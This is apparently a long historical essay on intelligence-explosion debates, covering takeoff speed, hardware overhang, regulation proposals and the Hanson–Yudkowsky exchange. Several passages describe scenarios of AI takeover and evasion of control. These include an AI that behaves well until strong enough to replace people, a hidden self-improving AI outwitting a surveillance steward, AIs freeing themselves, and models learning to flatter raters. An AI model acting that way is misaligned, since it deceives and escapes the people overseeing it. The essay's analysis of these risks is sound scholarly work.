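A more serious objection is that a general AI could take over the work people do in Sandberg's scenario. If every machine is specialised, people have to decide which machines to use, pass results between them, and notice problems that none of them handles. People supply the general intelligence, and improvement can't continue without them, so the takeoff is semiautomatic, as in Clemmensen's collaborative system. But a general AI that joined later would have all the specialised machines ready to use. Sandberg's scenario explains why a takeoff might start gradually, but not why it would stay gradual once general AI arrived.

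### Copying, testing and restarting

Voss expected machines to improve faster than people because developers can copy a program, test it and restart it. They could make a hundred copies, change each in a different way, and keep whichever did best. If one change in a hundred is an improvement, they have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one, and each failure uses only computer time. A surgeon who wanted to test a hundred brain implants would need a hundred volunteers, would have to wait for each to recover, and could not restore anyone the operation harmed.

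This is a strong argument against implants and genetic changes as a fast route to superintelligence, but a much weaker one against tools that stay outside the body, because developers can also copy, test and restart the software a person uses. Only the brain stays the same, so Voss needed to show that it would soon limit the combined system.

Voss also claimed that computers able to enhance people greatly could enhance themselves more. This is plausible for a machine that does the thinking itself. If it understands thinking well enough to improve a human mind, it should be able to improve its own, which is easier to inspect and change. The claim is much less plausible for a tool that depends on its user for the parts it can't do, because such a tool can enhance someone greatly without understanding anything about thinking. A search engine, for example, greatly increases what a person can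 find out, but it can't use what it finds to design a better search engine.

The claim also assumes that one can measure both enhancements on the same scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a recent philosophical paper, calls this the linear model of intelligence, which ranks all intelligent beings, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. The paper points out that without such a ranking, intelligence can't be what grows exponentially. A machine might improve its own programming enormously and still depend on people to choose sensible projects.

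Even on a single scale, easy experimentation doesn't guarantee a runaway. If useful changes become ten times rarer, the chance of finding one by testing a hundred copies falls from 63 percent to under 10 percent, and developers would need a thousand copies to restore the original chance. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) makes a broader criticism in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, arguing that the case for machines rapidly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people rests on growth assumptions that its defenders haven't adequately supported. Voss explained why machines could try more improvements than people, but his argument doesn't establish how much each success would improve them.

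Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, defined general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything" and wrote that an artificial general intelligence must be able to improve its own cognitive ability through self-directed learning.

He thought that very few people were trying to build one. At the panel he started with AI researchers and removed 80 percent of those remaining four times in a row, which leaves 0.16 percent, or 16 out of every 10,000. Because he used the same rough figure four times, the result is very sensitive to it. Removing 60 percent each time would leave 256, sixteen times as many.

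Voss and Sandberg agreed that few researchers were working on general intelligence, but we can't predict from that alone when it will arrive. Progress may be slow because the problem is hard, which may also be why researchers avoid it. Or it may be slow only because so few people are working on it, in which case one company could double the effort by hiring 16 people for every 10,000 in the field.

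### A network that trades

Stiegler expected the first superintelligence to be a worldwide network of people, markets and software. Vinge included a similar network among the routes in his 1993 essay, but Stiegler had already written about the Singularity. His article "Hypermedia and the Singularity" appeared in the January 1989 issue of *Analog*, according to Author Wars' bibliographic listing for it.

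By some definitions, this superintelligence already exists. *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who in 2010 described groups of people as superhuman intelligences when they work together through electronic networks, with software and vast online libraries. The essay adds that new machines come from a large system of tools, in which human ingenuity is only one component. A new AI therefore has to compete with everything that people and their existing machines can do together, which is far more than one person can do. But a market is better at combining what many people know than at following one long line of thought, so a machine might far outperform it at some kinds of research long before doing so at everything.

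Stiegler thought the network would absorb separate machines by trading with them. Comparative advantage helps explain why a machine might trade with people even if it were better than them at everything. Suppose a machine can make ten designs or ten parts in a day, while a human firm can make one design or five parts. For each part it makes, the machine gives up a design, but the firm gives up only a fifth of one. If the firm trades two parts for each design, the machine gets twice as many parts as it could have made in the same time, and the firm gets a design for two parts instead of five. Both gain, and if the machine stops making its own parts, it comes to depend on the firm.

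The obvious reply draws on Voss's point about copying. The machine buys parts because its time is limited, but a second copy could make ten parts a day. Once running that copy costs less than the parts, the machine has no reason to buy them at a price that people can live on. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes a model by Hanson in which computers at first complement human labour, which tends to raise the demand for skilled workers. As AI becomes cheaper, it starts to replace them, and wages fall along with the price of computers. Whether people still do well depends on whether they keep their share of the capital. People could therefore go on trading with machines while contributing less and less to the next round of improvement.

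Trade also doesn't turn two parties into one, since countries that trade heavily remain separate and sometimes go to war. Stiegler's scenario requires the machine to respect property and contracts even when taking what it needs would be easier. Whether it would do so depends on its goals and on whether anyone can enforce the rules. Stiegler himself did not overrate the political side of his network. Reason reported that he joked at the conference that he would recognise a superintelligence when it could teach California's politicians about supply and demand, and that probably no intelligence was strong enough to do that.

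Voss worried about who would control an obedient superintelligence, a problem that remains even if its designers succeed completely. In another session at the conference, Sandberg defined a friendly AI as one whose actions benefit humans and don't harm them. An obedient AI needn't meet that definition, because its owner may want to harm people.

Voss's concern applies to any takeoff that needs people. If the same five people approve every round, humans are in the loop, but those five have power over everyone else. In the scenarios of Sandberg and Stiegler, many more people take part, so one group would have more difficulty seizing control. The process would also be harder to stop, because no single person's refusal would halt the next round.

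### When early means gradual

Sandberg continued to work on the theory of the Singularity after the panel, and his 2009 survey lists nine meanings of the word. It also separates some of the questions that the conference's definitions had combined. A takeoff can be local, happening to one entity or a small group, or global, happening to the whole economy. Under this distinction, Voss's self-improving machine is a local takeoff and Stiegler's network is a global one. A takeoff can also be fast or slow, and Sandberg distinguished the timescales of computers, hardware development, human life and history.

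One model in the survey, by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, treats AIs and human computer scientists as one community. The number of humans stays constant, but money buys more AIs, and the larger the community, the faster the price of computing power falls. If computing power per dollar starts by doubling every four years, the community becomes infinitely large in less than five years at one level of spending, in about 11 years at a tenth of that, and in a little over 21 years at a hundredth. A hundredfold cut in spending therefore makes the wait less than five times as long.

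But Solomonoff's model treats humans and AIs as interchangeable. No task in it requires a human, so the human share of the work shrinks towards zero without slowing progress. Anyone who expects people to remain necessary for part of each round will therefore reject the model, whatever its numbers.

Sandberg concluded that extremely rapid growth is likely if "mental capital", meaning the ability to do skilled mental work, becomes cheap to copy. This is close to what Voss had argued in 2001. Sandberg also noted a lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur, and considered this perhaps the most important and hardest problem in the field. In *What if we succeed*, the slides for a 2013 talk, he saw no reason to think that the transition from "village idiot to Einstein" would be slow.

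In October 2010, Sandberg and Carl Shulman, of the Singularity Institute, offered a reason why a takeoff's date might affect its speed. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) starts from a common argument for human-level AI before 2060. According to this argument, cheap hardware as powerful as the brain will arrive within several decades, and the necessary software will follow within another two. Shulman and Sandberg questioned whether the software would follow that soon.

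Sandberg explained their reasoning on his blog. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but AI had not improved as radically. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) suggested that serial bottlenecks, steps that have to happen one after another, might have held AI back. Researchers need the results of one experiment before they can design the next, and 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten.

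If the software is easy to develop, the first human-level AI will arrive early, when hardware is only just good enough. It will need nearly the largest computer its makers can afford, so they can't run many copies, and the takeoff can't happen until more hardware is available. If the software is hard to develop, hardware will keep improving while researchers work on the bottlenecks. When they succeed, they will have far more computing power than one AI needs, which Sandberg called a "hardware overhang". They can then run many copies at once, or run one much faster.

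For example, suppose the software arrives twenty years after the hardware is good enough, and the price of computing halves every two years. The money that would have paid for one AI at the start of that period now pays for about a thousand, so the AIs might outnumber the research team on the first day. If the software had arrived as soon as the hardware was good enough, human researchers would have greatly outnumbered the AI and still done most of the work.

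Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a Singularity that is both late and smooth. This is a problem for his position at the panel, where he had expected general intelligence to arrive late and join the existing systems gently. One possible defence is that the specialised systems would already be using most of the computers and have made the easy discoveries. But their owners could give those computers to a general AI if it made better use of them, so the defence works only if the specialised systems remain competitive.

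Current methods weaken the claim that early takeoffs are gradual. Training a large AI model takes far more computation than running one copy, so even a developer that used all its computers for training has an overhang, because those computers can run a great many copies as soon as the model is finished.

Forethought's more recent *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) considers what happens once AI systems have taken over AI research and human bottlenecks are gone. It estimates a probability of about 60 percent that better software alone would then compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year. This estimate is a judgement and depends on assumptions about how quickly improvements become harder to find, which Thorstad thinks lack support.

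### Specialised and general systems in 2026

Sandberg was right that specialised systems would come first. For most of the two decades after the panel, the most successful AI programs each did one thing, such as playing a board game, translating text or recognising faces. But the leading developers of 2026 build general models, which they and their customers adapt to particular jobs. As described above, training on an enormous variety of material before this adaptation lets the models avoid much of the bias–variance problem.

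His expectation that general intelligence would join existing systems has held up better. Many people use general models inside search engines, office programs and programming tools that predate them. Developers also connect the models to specialised software. However, the general model increasingly decides which tool to use, whereas people made that choice in Sandberg's scenario.

Some researchers still think generality is the wrong aim. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), whose authors include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argues that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful sense, and that an intelligence doesn't need to be general to be extremely useful. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*, the authors give the example of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen,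 who they say is good at chess only by human standards. But the paper recommends that systems first acquire generic knowledge through self-supervised learning, in which a program learns from data that nobody has labelled. This is quite different from building each specialised machine separately, so the paper supports Sandberg's view of what is useful more than his view of how people would build it.

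Voss was right that a general learner could take over jobs from many specialised programs, and his 0.16 percent is long out of date, since large companies now pursue general AI openly. But his own career shows why specialised products were attractive. InTechnology, a podcast from the chip maker Intel, introduced him as one of three people who coined the term "artificial general intelligence". While his company, Aigo.ai, was still working towards it, the company had a commercial chatbot that businesses such as the florist 1-800-Flowers used.

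Stiegler's forecast is the hardest to check, because almost any advance in AI draws on a worldwide network of people, firms and software. His idea of living with machines by trading with them still has supporters. In January 2026 Sandberg, More, Yudkowsky and Natasha Vita-More, a former president of the Extropy Institute, debated the future of AI online, with an introduction by Voss. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), by a writer who openly sides with the transhumanists, reports an argument that peaceful coexistence should rest on trade and mutual concessions, because AIs treated as slaves will find ways to free themselves.

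The debaters also discussed augmentation, but for a different reason than in 2001, when Sandberg expected enhanced people to be well established before general AI arrived. In 2026, Mindplex presents augmenting the brain as perhaps the safer path if nobody can make powerful AI share human values. Yudkowsky remained sceptical. As a fallback in case AI proves too dangerous, augmentation would need time to work, and if Voss was right about copying and testing, people would probably get that time only if they slowed AI down.

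## Goertzel and Hibbard: keeping people in control by design or by law

Clemmensen and Yudkowsky had expected people to stop being involved once they were no longer needed. Ben Goertzel and Bill Hibbard, who both subscribed to SL4, asked whether people should stay in charge anyway. Goertzel, an AI researcher developing a system called Novamente, considered having a machine that would consult the whole human race slow AI down so that people could keep up. Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted elected governments to do it.

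### A "semi-hard takeoff"

On 23 May 2003 Goertzel told SL4 that the argument over regulating AI was mainly about speed. If AI arrives gradually, governments have time to regulate it and researchers have time to review each other's designs. If one project has a radical insight and its program then improves itself, there probably isn't time for either. He projected a "semi-hard takeoff", which he didn't find very reassuring. Hibbard (2003) quoted the passage three days later in his reply, *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*.

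Goertzel did not say in that passage how long a semi-hard takeoff would take. Nine months later he described Yudkowsky's hard takeoff as lasting hours or minutes, so by "semi-hard" he presumably meant something slower than that but still too fast for a legislature. The term describes only speed, despite its resemblance to "semiautomatic".

Hibbard expected to have much more time. He thought the first intelligent machines might be decades away, and the Singularity years or decades after that. One reason was what he called the grounding problem: a program can't reason intelligently about horses unless it connects the word to the sight, sound, smell and touch of horses. He also thought a superintelligent machine might need a lot of experience to mature, as higher animals generally take longer to grow up than lower ones.

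Neither reason looks very strong now. Language models reason usefully about horses without having smelled or touched one. Even if the first machine takes years to mature, its owners can copy it afterwards, so the delay happens only once.

### Goertzel's steward

In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, an essay dated 17 February, Goertzel (2004) described two kinds of AI that people might build, under the slogan "AI Buddha versus AI Big Brother". He took the word "Transcension" from a novel by Damien Broderick and used it for any fundamental change that technology makes to life and mind, whether fast or slow.

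The AI Buddha would rewrite itself repeatedly, become vastly superintelligent, and try to spread happiness, growth and choice through the universe. The AI Big Brother, which Goertzel also called a Singularity Steward, would mainly aim for stability. It would be only somewhat smarter than people, and would want more intelligence only if it faced an outside threat such as an alien invasion. Its job would be to keep human life roughly as it is, with less disease and hunger, and to stop anyone from building something that could destroy it.

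The steward would search surveillance data for people whose work might lead to dangerous technologies. It might also scan brains worldwide in real time for murderous thoughts and for thoughts about molecular assemblers or self-modifying AI. In extreme cases it might alter the brains of rebellious AI researchers. Goertzel disliked all this, but thought it might be the best option if nobody could work out soon enough what repeated self-improvement does to an AI.

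Within those limits he thought life could be very good, with small city-states of like-minded people and spectacular growth in mathematics, music and art. Meanwhile the steward and selected scientists would experiment, very slowly, with technologies that could bring about a Transcension. The steward's hard-wired code would let it move towards one only if both it and the vast majority of humans agreed.

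Goertzel wanted the steward to be a "global brain mindplex". He used "mindplex" to mean a mind made up of other minds, human and artificial, that is more intelligent than any of them. An AI would collect the thoughts of everyone on Earth, combine them into deeper ones and send these back, then collect the new thoughts people had in response. Stiegler's network also joined people to machines, but through trade, whereas Goertzel's used a central system to combine their thoughts.

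People would therefore contribute to this steward in two ways, by supplying ideas and by giving or refusing consent. But the ideas they receive from the mindplex would affect whether they consent. Witham had pointed out in 1996 that a servant can steer a master by choosing what to present, and this steward could also read people's minds. Goertzel ruled out deception. He considered lying to people about whether they could go on living as before, and launching a Transcension against their will, but he thought it more ethical to persuade them that the rewards were worth the risk. Even an honest steward would have to decide which of several billion opinions to combine, and how.

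The steward also complicates the test of whether the next round could begin without a person's contribution, because machines might be able to begin it and only the rule would stop them. The takeoff would stay semiautomatic because of that rule, so it would become autonomous as soon as the rule failed. This is a good reason to want a steward that doesn't rewrite itself, and Goertzel thought such a machine would be much easier to design than one that stays benevolent while rewriting itself.

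### The alternative of letting the AI develop alone

Goertzel still tentatively preferred the AI Buddha, although he considered it riskier. He worried mainly that nobody knew which goals survive when an AI rewrites itself many times. He suspected that a specific rule such as "Don't kill humans" would get lost, and that an abstract principle would be more likely to survive. He therefore proposed "Voluntary Joyous Growth", under which the AI would maximise happiness, growth and choice. He wanted to build these values into the way the AI thinks as well as teach them to it. In Novamente, for example, the part that invents concepts could earn a reward for concepts that contain new patterns or lead to pleasant thoughts.

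He thought an AI was unlikely to seize everything for itself unless someone programmed it with a lust for power. But Clemmensen had already noticed that intelligence helps with almost any goal, and the same is true of power. An AI that wants to fill the universe with new patterns could use the matter people are made of.

Goertzel saw part of this problem. He admitted that an AI pursuing only joy and growth would probably not keep the human race around, and he added choice to the principle partly for that reason. But choice was only one of three things to weigh, so people would have some influence over the AI Buddha's decisions but no veto. When two beings want incompatible things, the AI sides with the one whose choice leads to more joy and growth overall. If the universe contains minds far more capable of both than people are, people will usually lose.

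The steward gives them a veto but creates a political problem instead. Goertzel thought that some power bloc would most likely build the steward to serve its own interests. He saw two ways to avoid this. The world's politics could become more rational and ethical, or a small group with good intentions could build it first.

He proposed delaying the choice between the two AIs. Researchers would first study AI below human level, as quickly and carefully as they could, and tell the public what they found. If self-modifying AI looked too dangerous, people would build the steward. If the danger looked acceptable compared with other dangers, they would build advanced AI as fast as possible. He conceded that such experiments would have limited value, because a Transcension makes earlier understanding obsolete. This limitation is more serious than he made it sound, because an AI too weak to resist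 its makers can't show them what it would do if it were strong enough, which is the main thing they need to know before choosing.

### Hibbard's case for regulation

Goertzel mentioned that Hibbard wanted a democratic process to decide such questions, but wasn't sure he agreed. Hibbard had made his case on SL4 the previous spring, on 9 May 2003, when he criticised the Singularity Institute's guidelines for Friendly AI for leaving out politics. He wrote that the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers, not the five-thousand-dollar ones on researchers' desks. He expected corporations to give their AIs the goal of making profits, and governments to give theirs the goal of political and military power. He argued that only a strong public movement, with a government agency to enforce its demands, could make these organisations protect everyone's interests.

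Yudkowsky answered the next day that few people want to destroy the world, and that the danger was that someone would do it by accident. He knew of no guidelines that would make a project safe unless the researchers already understood the problem well enough to have written them. If he was right, inspecting projects for compliance with guidelines would not help much. On 11 May Hibbard pointed out that officials already regulate the design of nuclear plants, and said he had never claimed it would be simple to do the same for AI.

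On 26 May Hibbard set out three policies. Governments could prohibit AI, as Bill Joy had advocated. They could allow it without regulation, which Hibbard took to be the view of the Singularity Institute and most of SL4. Or they could allow it and regulate it.

He thought prohibition would fail because people want the wealth and leisure that AI would bring, and because nobody can stop outlaws from building it without halting technical progress everywhere. He thought unregulated AI would almost certainly be unsafe, since some institution would cut corners for its own benefit. It would also be politically impossible, because science fiction had prepared the public to be frightened, and once machines began to surprise people with their intelligence, politicians would regulate AI just as they regulate nuclear power. He called regulation the best of a set of bad alternatives, but didn't want it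 to start until some project achieved a breakthrough, because before then it would only hinder research.

Yudkowsky replied the same day with a challenge to name one specific rule, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity. He said every previous advocate of regulation had failed to do so. On 29 May Hibbard proposed a rule for every learning machine above a certain speed, which he guessed should be about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Such a machine could start with only one "reinforcement value", meaning the thing it learns to bring about, and this had to be human happiness. He would have exempted harmless uses case by case.

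He proposed two ways to enforce this. In the strict version, only a government project could build such machines, much as only the government had been allowed to build nuclear weapons. Chips above a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of N would go only to inspected computing centres, or would stop working in large clusters without an inspection certificate. The police would recruit informers, since an ambitious project needs many people and some of them will quarrel. In the looser version, private projects could get licences if they accepted inspectors on their design teams and convinced the inspectors that the designs complied. Treaties and an international inspection body would cover other countries.

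This is detailed enough to meet Yudkowsky's challenge, but it is harder to say whether it would work. Hibbard himself imagined that Novamente might reach human-level intelligence with 10¹¹ operations per second, in which case one unrestricted chip of 10¹² would be ten times as powerful as necessary. The limit is also too low for current hardware. A single high-end AI chip now performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the low precision that AI training uses, so a regulator would have to keep revising N.

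The strict version also comes close to the prohibition Hibbard had called impossible, because it allows only the government to build advanced AI and needs the same policing. Its advantages over a complete ban are that talented designers could join the legal project instead of an illegal one, and the public would still get the benefits of AI.

Yudkowsky was not persuaded, and wrote the same day that Congress was dangerous because it couldn't understand how little it knew. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the Singularity Institute.

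Hibbard needed enforcement by regulators only until the Singularity. After that, enforcement would be the concern of the AIs, which he hoped would be safe. One objection was that regulators would hold AI back to a level they could understand. Hibbard replied that safe AIs could design more intelligent ones and check each other's work. Goertzel's steward would have kept asking for consent, whereas in Hibbard's scheme people approve the first safe designs and later rounds of design can run without them.

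### Training machines to value happiness

Hibbard thought people would remain involved in another way. If an AI's reward is human happiness, he wrote, humans stay "in the loop" of its thoughts, and its values can change as theirs do. People in this role would influence the AI without making its decisions, much as a patient's temperature influences a doctor's treatment.

Hibbard's regulation used a program to define happiness. Experts on human behaviour would train the program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected on 29 May that a drug or quintillions of microscopic mannequins could satisfy this definition. Worse, the AI would appear to work properly until it was powerful enough to replace people with the mannequins.

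The next day Hibbard answered that this described a crude reflex and not intelligence. He argued that a baby first loves its mother for warmth, milk and smiles, and that these values grow richer as it learns about her. An intelligent AI, he said, would similarly learn that happiness goes with family, freedom, friends and meaningful work. He added that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

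The example of the wife works for a human being, who has many values besides liking a sound. With a better model of the world, an AI can learn what makes people happy in the ordinary sense, but that knowledge doesn't make it want them to be happy if its reward comes from something else. Hibbard had made nearly the same point on 26 May, when he wrote that values and intelligence are independent.

The argument resumed on 5 June 2006, when Hibbard (2006) replied in *Two draft papers* to drafts of two book chapters by Yudkowsky. One draft used a 2001 paper by Hibbard as an example of failure and described his AI filling the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard said that no superintelligence would make such a silly mistake. Yudkowsky later quoted him in *Magical Categories* as complaining of a "preference for drama over reason".

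Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as people would. Suppose someone trains an AI with pictures of smiling people as good examples and pictures of dogs, cats and boats as bad ones. It later encounters a molecular smiley face. It can easily distinguish this from a person, but its training doesn't determine whether the smiley belongs with the good examples or the bad ones. More intelligence won't settle the question, because the answer depends on what the trainers had in mind.

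On 15 June Hibbard replied that people constantly rely on agreeing about such things, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to agree too if it were rewarded for agreeing with humans. Yudkowsky had already objected that tiny loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" might then count as agreement. His warning seems right, since rewarding agreement has the same weakness as the first reward, but as Hibbard complained, it doesn't prove that the method must fail. Developers now train AI models partly on human ratings, and the results give some support to both men, because the models mostly learn what people mean but also learn to flatter them.

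On 7 June Hibbard had already repudiated the part of his 2001 paper that called for hard-wired recognition of human emotions. By then he wanted the AI to keep learning, though he still wasn't sure that the old version was bound to fail. He still believed in regulation. The index on his website, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, lists a May 2006 comment asking the Singularity Summit to include someone who favoured regulating AI but not banning it. According to the index, he became a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, in December 2012.

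### Does the careful group lose the race?

The main objection to both proposals is that a group waiting for people will fall behind one that doesn't. Hibbard put it on his own list on 26 May, saying that regulation might slow down the projects that obey it and let an unsafe project create the Singularity first.

He replied that outlaws would be slower still, because they would have to hide their computers, designers and network use. If governments enforced the rules aggressively, large companies would obey and put their resources into safe AI. The US government might also start its own project. He noted that the American defence budget was about $400 billion a year and thought frightened voters might support spending on that scale.

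This reply contains two claims, that the legal project would have more resources and that the outlaws would have fewer. The illustration used earlier for the September 1998 debate shows that they aren't equally useful. In it, people need a week in every round, and a rival that skips the human part never needs more than eight weeks in total. Even if the careful group were so rich that its machines finished instantly, it would still need a week per round for the people, so a rival that started at the same time would overtake it at the eighth round.

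Suppose instead that the careful group has ordinary computers, but that hiding forces the rival to use a tenth of the computing power, so each round takes it ten times as long. The rival's first ten rounds take about 80 weeks, compared with 18 for the careful group, and it doesn't catch up until about the 72nd round. The numbers are invented, but the difference is general, because more money doesn't shorten the time that people spend thinking, whereas enforcement slows computing, which is the only part of the work that the rival does. A Manhattan Project for safe AI would therefore help less than inspecting chip factories, unless it also gave the careful group a long head start.

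All this assumes that the law can reach anyone who builds unregulated AI. Hibbard called the possibility of unregulated AI in other countries "a disturbing problem". He hoped that non-democracies would continue to disappear and that democracies, being richer, would create a safe Singularity before anyone else created an unsafe one. The first hope has not worked out so far, and China is now one of the two leading countries in AI. The second requires the safe project to race the others, which gives it the same reason they have to shorten inspections. Hibbard also warned that an AI that grew quickly without overthrowing governments at once might provoke a "national security war over AI".

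Yudkowsky worried less about rivalry between people who understood what they were doing, because he thought anyone capable of building a Friendly AI would also know how to cooperate. He feared people who lacked that understanding but had enough computing power to produce an AI by brute force. This makes the objection more serious, because the group that skips the human part may also have learned the least about safety.

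Goertzel's proposal deals with rivals more directly, because the steward watches everyone and stops any rival it finds. But somebody has to build the steward before a rival builds something stronger, so the race still takes place, only earlier. The steward's builders would have one advantage, because they need a machine only slightly smarter than people and so have fewer rounds to complete. Once the steward is running, the danger comes from a single project that escapes its notice. The steward isn't supposed to improve itself, so a hidden AI that does would eventually outwit it. Goertzel had used a similar argument against a police state run by people, where better surveillance would lead rebels to develop better countermeasures.

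He also argued that caution might make the project more likely to succeed, because fewer people will try to stop it if they are promised every effort to let them go on living as they do now. This is probably true of a project that needs public money, land or electricity. But caution doesn't help against a small group working in secret, which needs no one's approval.

In July 2026 the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked for ways to pace automated AI development deliberately. These have to include something that outsiders can measure, as Hibbard's N was meant to be. The time per round, which Ord wants companies to report, would measure pace more directly than computing power. The methods also have to bind groups that would rather not wait. In the illustration, a careful group that gives its people a week in every round needs a ten-week lead to finish the tenth round at the same time as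 an equally well-equipped rival that doesn't wait, and a twenty-week lead to finish the twentieth.

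## Teams that improve their own tools: Engelbart, the 2008 debate and today's AI laboratories

Goertzel and Hibbard both feared that one project might get so far ahead that nobody could stop it. In late 2008, ten years after Hanson and Yudkowsky's exchange on the Extropians list, the two argued in a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias about how likely that was. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) republished the posts with some of the comments. "Foom" was a nickname for an AI rapidly improving its own abilities. Hanson began with a business plan that didn't involve AI.

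### UberTool and Engelbart's laboratory

Hanson observed that people use tools to improve other tools, and that these improvements sometimes form a loop. For example, a compiler, which turns human-readable code into machine instructions, helps engineers write chip-design software. That software helps them design a faster chip, and the compiler then runs faster on that chip. If the loop is short and each tool helps the next one a lot, the whole set can improve quickly. Hanson called this a storm of mutual improvement. He thought such storms usually ended soon, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

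He then imagined a company called UberTool, which has found a promising set of such tools and plans to spend millions improving them together. It might sell a few minor patents, but it keeps the main improvements to itself and uses them to make its own tool developers more productive. It continues this closed process until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked readers to imagine they were venture capitalists and say what would convince them that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

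Yudkowsky answered that UberTool would need something in the same class as animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, though he thought farming was too low a standard. He would also distrust an UberTool that talked about return on investment, because people who really believed in such a plan wouldn't act that way.

The next day Hanson named Douglas Engelbart as the person who had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, proposed building computer tools that would make people better at intellectual work, including building better tools. His team spent years on this, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing, which almost nobody had seen before.

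Hanson thought Engelbart's team had nearly ideal conditions for improving its own tools. Engelbart knew what computers would be good for long before most people did, he had a detailed idea of the tools, and he had skilled people to make them. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools did not seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that the team would have done much better even if it could have seen modern software, because an effective tool also needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of AIs, or a single AI, to do what Engelbart's team could not.

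One laboratory is a small sample, Engelbart never claimed that his team might take over the world, and the loss of funding makes it harder to know how far his loop could have gone. But Hanson's most telling observation is that he saw no sign of the team speeding up even while the funding lasted. Its pace should have risen visibly if better tools had made the team much better at making tools.

### Yudkowsky's answer: not recursive enough

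Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart would have failed even if he had tried to run an UberTool. He thought Engelbart had underestimated how much thinking happens unconsciously.

His example was writing. Engelbart was right that cutting and pasting on a computer is far easier than retyping a page. But if he overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's effort went into dealing with the typewriter, a gain he expected to be 20 percent would be only 2 percent, because most of the effort goes into finding good sentences and arguments, which a text editor can't help with. The same is true of inventing software. If people get their new ideas in the shower, a better screen makes it easier to type them up but does little to produce more of them.

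So each gain led only to a much smaller one. Yudkowsky compared the process to a chain reaction in uranium, and put Engelbart's k, the ratio in the earlier illustrations, at "way less than 1". In one example, a 50 percent gain in productivity leads to a further 10 percent, then 1 percent, and then the process stops. The team ends up about 67 percent more productive, but it can't improve faster than the outside world if the outside world has a thousand times as many brains.

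Engelbart's team depended on the outside world for its computers, its electricity and most of the progress it used. Yudkowsky calculated that if a firm produces only 1 percent of the progress it relies on, making its own people 50 percent more productive speeds up that progress by half a percent. He wrote that to get a foom, a project has to bring in-house as many as possible of the processes that drive it. A tool that was a mind might do this, because it could take over more and more of the intellectual work done by people outside the project.

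Yudkowsky offered this explanation forty years after Engelbart's demonstration, and admitted that he was inferring a great deal from a single paper. He had already raised the underlying idea in comments on an earlier post, where he listed how quickly a competitor's output becomes its input as one reason for large gaps between competitors. Hanson had replied that he wasn't sure he understood it, and didn't see why AIs should accumulate advantages faster than human tool teams.

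But the two explanations lead to different expectations about a laboratory whose tools can think. On Yudkowsky's account, it should speed up as its tools take over the hidden part of the work. On Hanson's, useful insights will still be small and numerous, and many will leak. He believed such leaks were the main reason farming and industry had produced much smaller gaps between competitors than the origin of life did, when one form seems to have eliminated every other.

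### The last one percent

Yudkowsky's next post was about nanotechnology, but it contains his clearest description of a nearly closed loop. He pointed out that self-replication comes in degrees. A machine might make 25, 90 or 99 percent of itself and still need one expensive computer chip from an outside supplier.

A factory that makes everything except that chip can produce copies of itself very cheaply. But if the supplier sells only a hundred chips a month, only a hundred new factories can be built each month, no matter how many are already running. Once the factories can make the chip too, each can build another, and their number can double repeatedly. Going from 99 to 100 percent saves hardly any money, but it means the supplier no longer limits how fast the factories multiply.

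Yudkowsky used the point to argue for a gradual outcome. If 25 countries are racing and sharing some of their results, he argued, no country suddenly becomes the only one with self-replicating machines, because the others already have machines that do most of the work of replicating themselves. He was willing to believe in a smooth ascent to nanotechnology, mainly because design and debugging would remain difficult after manufacturing became easy.

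He was less comfortable with the case where the machines do the designing. He imagined a race to copy human brains into computers, in which one country produces copies healthy enough to do research a day before its rivals. It sets them to work on copying brains. If they think a thousand times as fast as people, they get almost three years of work done in that day. The rivals' copies also do most of what a researcher does, but they can't contribute yet because they suffer seizures and memory faults. A country that is 99 percent of the way there can still compete in manufacturing, but it may not be able to in research if the missing part is whatever lets the copies work without help.

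### Compilers, S-curves and experiments

A couple of years after the debate, Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar, criticised the idea of a singularity on his blog. He agreed that computers had been helping to improve later computers since the first compiler and the first circuit-design software, and that the resulting growth might look exponential, or even faster, for a time. But he argued that all such growth eventually levels off in an S-curve, because the matter and energy within reach are limited.

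The argument about matter proves little, since the physical limits on computing are so far away that progress could pass human ability long before it levelled off. Szabo also remarked that decades of faster hardware had hardly made chatbots better at passing for people, but language models have since broken that trend.

Szabo's point about learning has held up better. He had worked with programs that evolve other programs, which do well only when a computer can simulate the problem accurately, as it can with an electric circuit. He thought it was useless to evolve a better method of evolution, because the only way to find out how well an altered method works is to run it. AI researchers have a similar difficulty today. To find out whether a change to the training process helps, they usually have to train a model with it, often a small one. A cleverer researcher can choose better experiments,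 but each still takes computer time.

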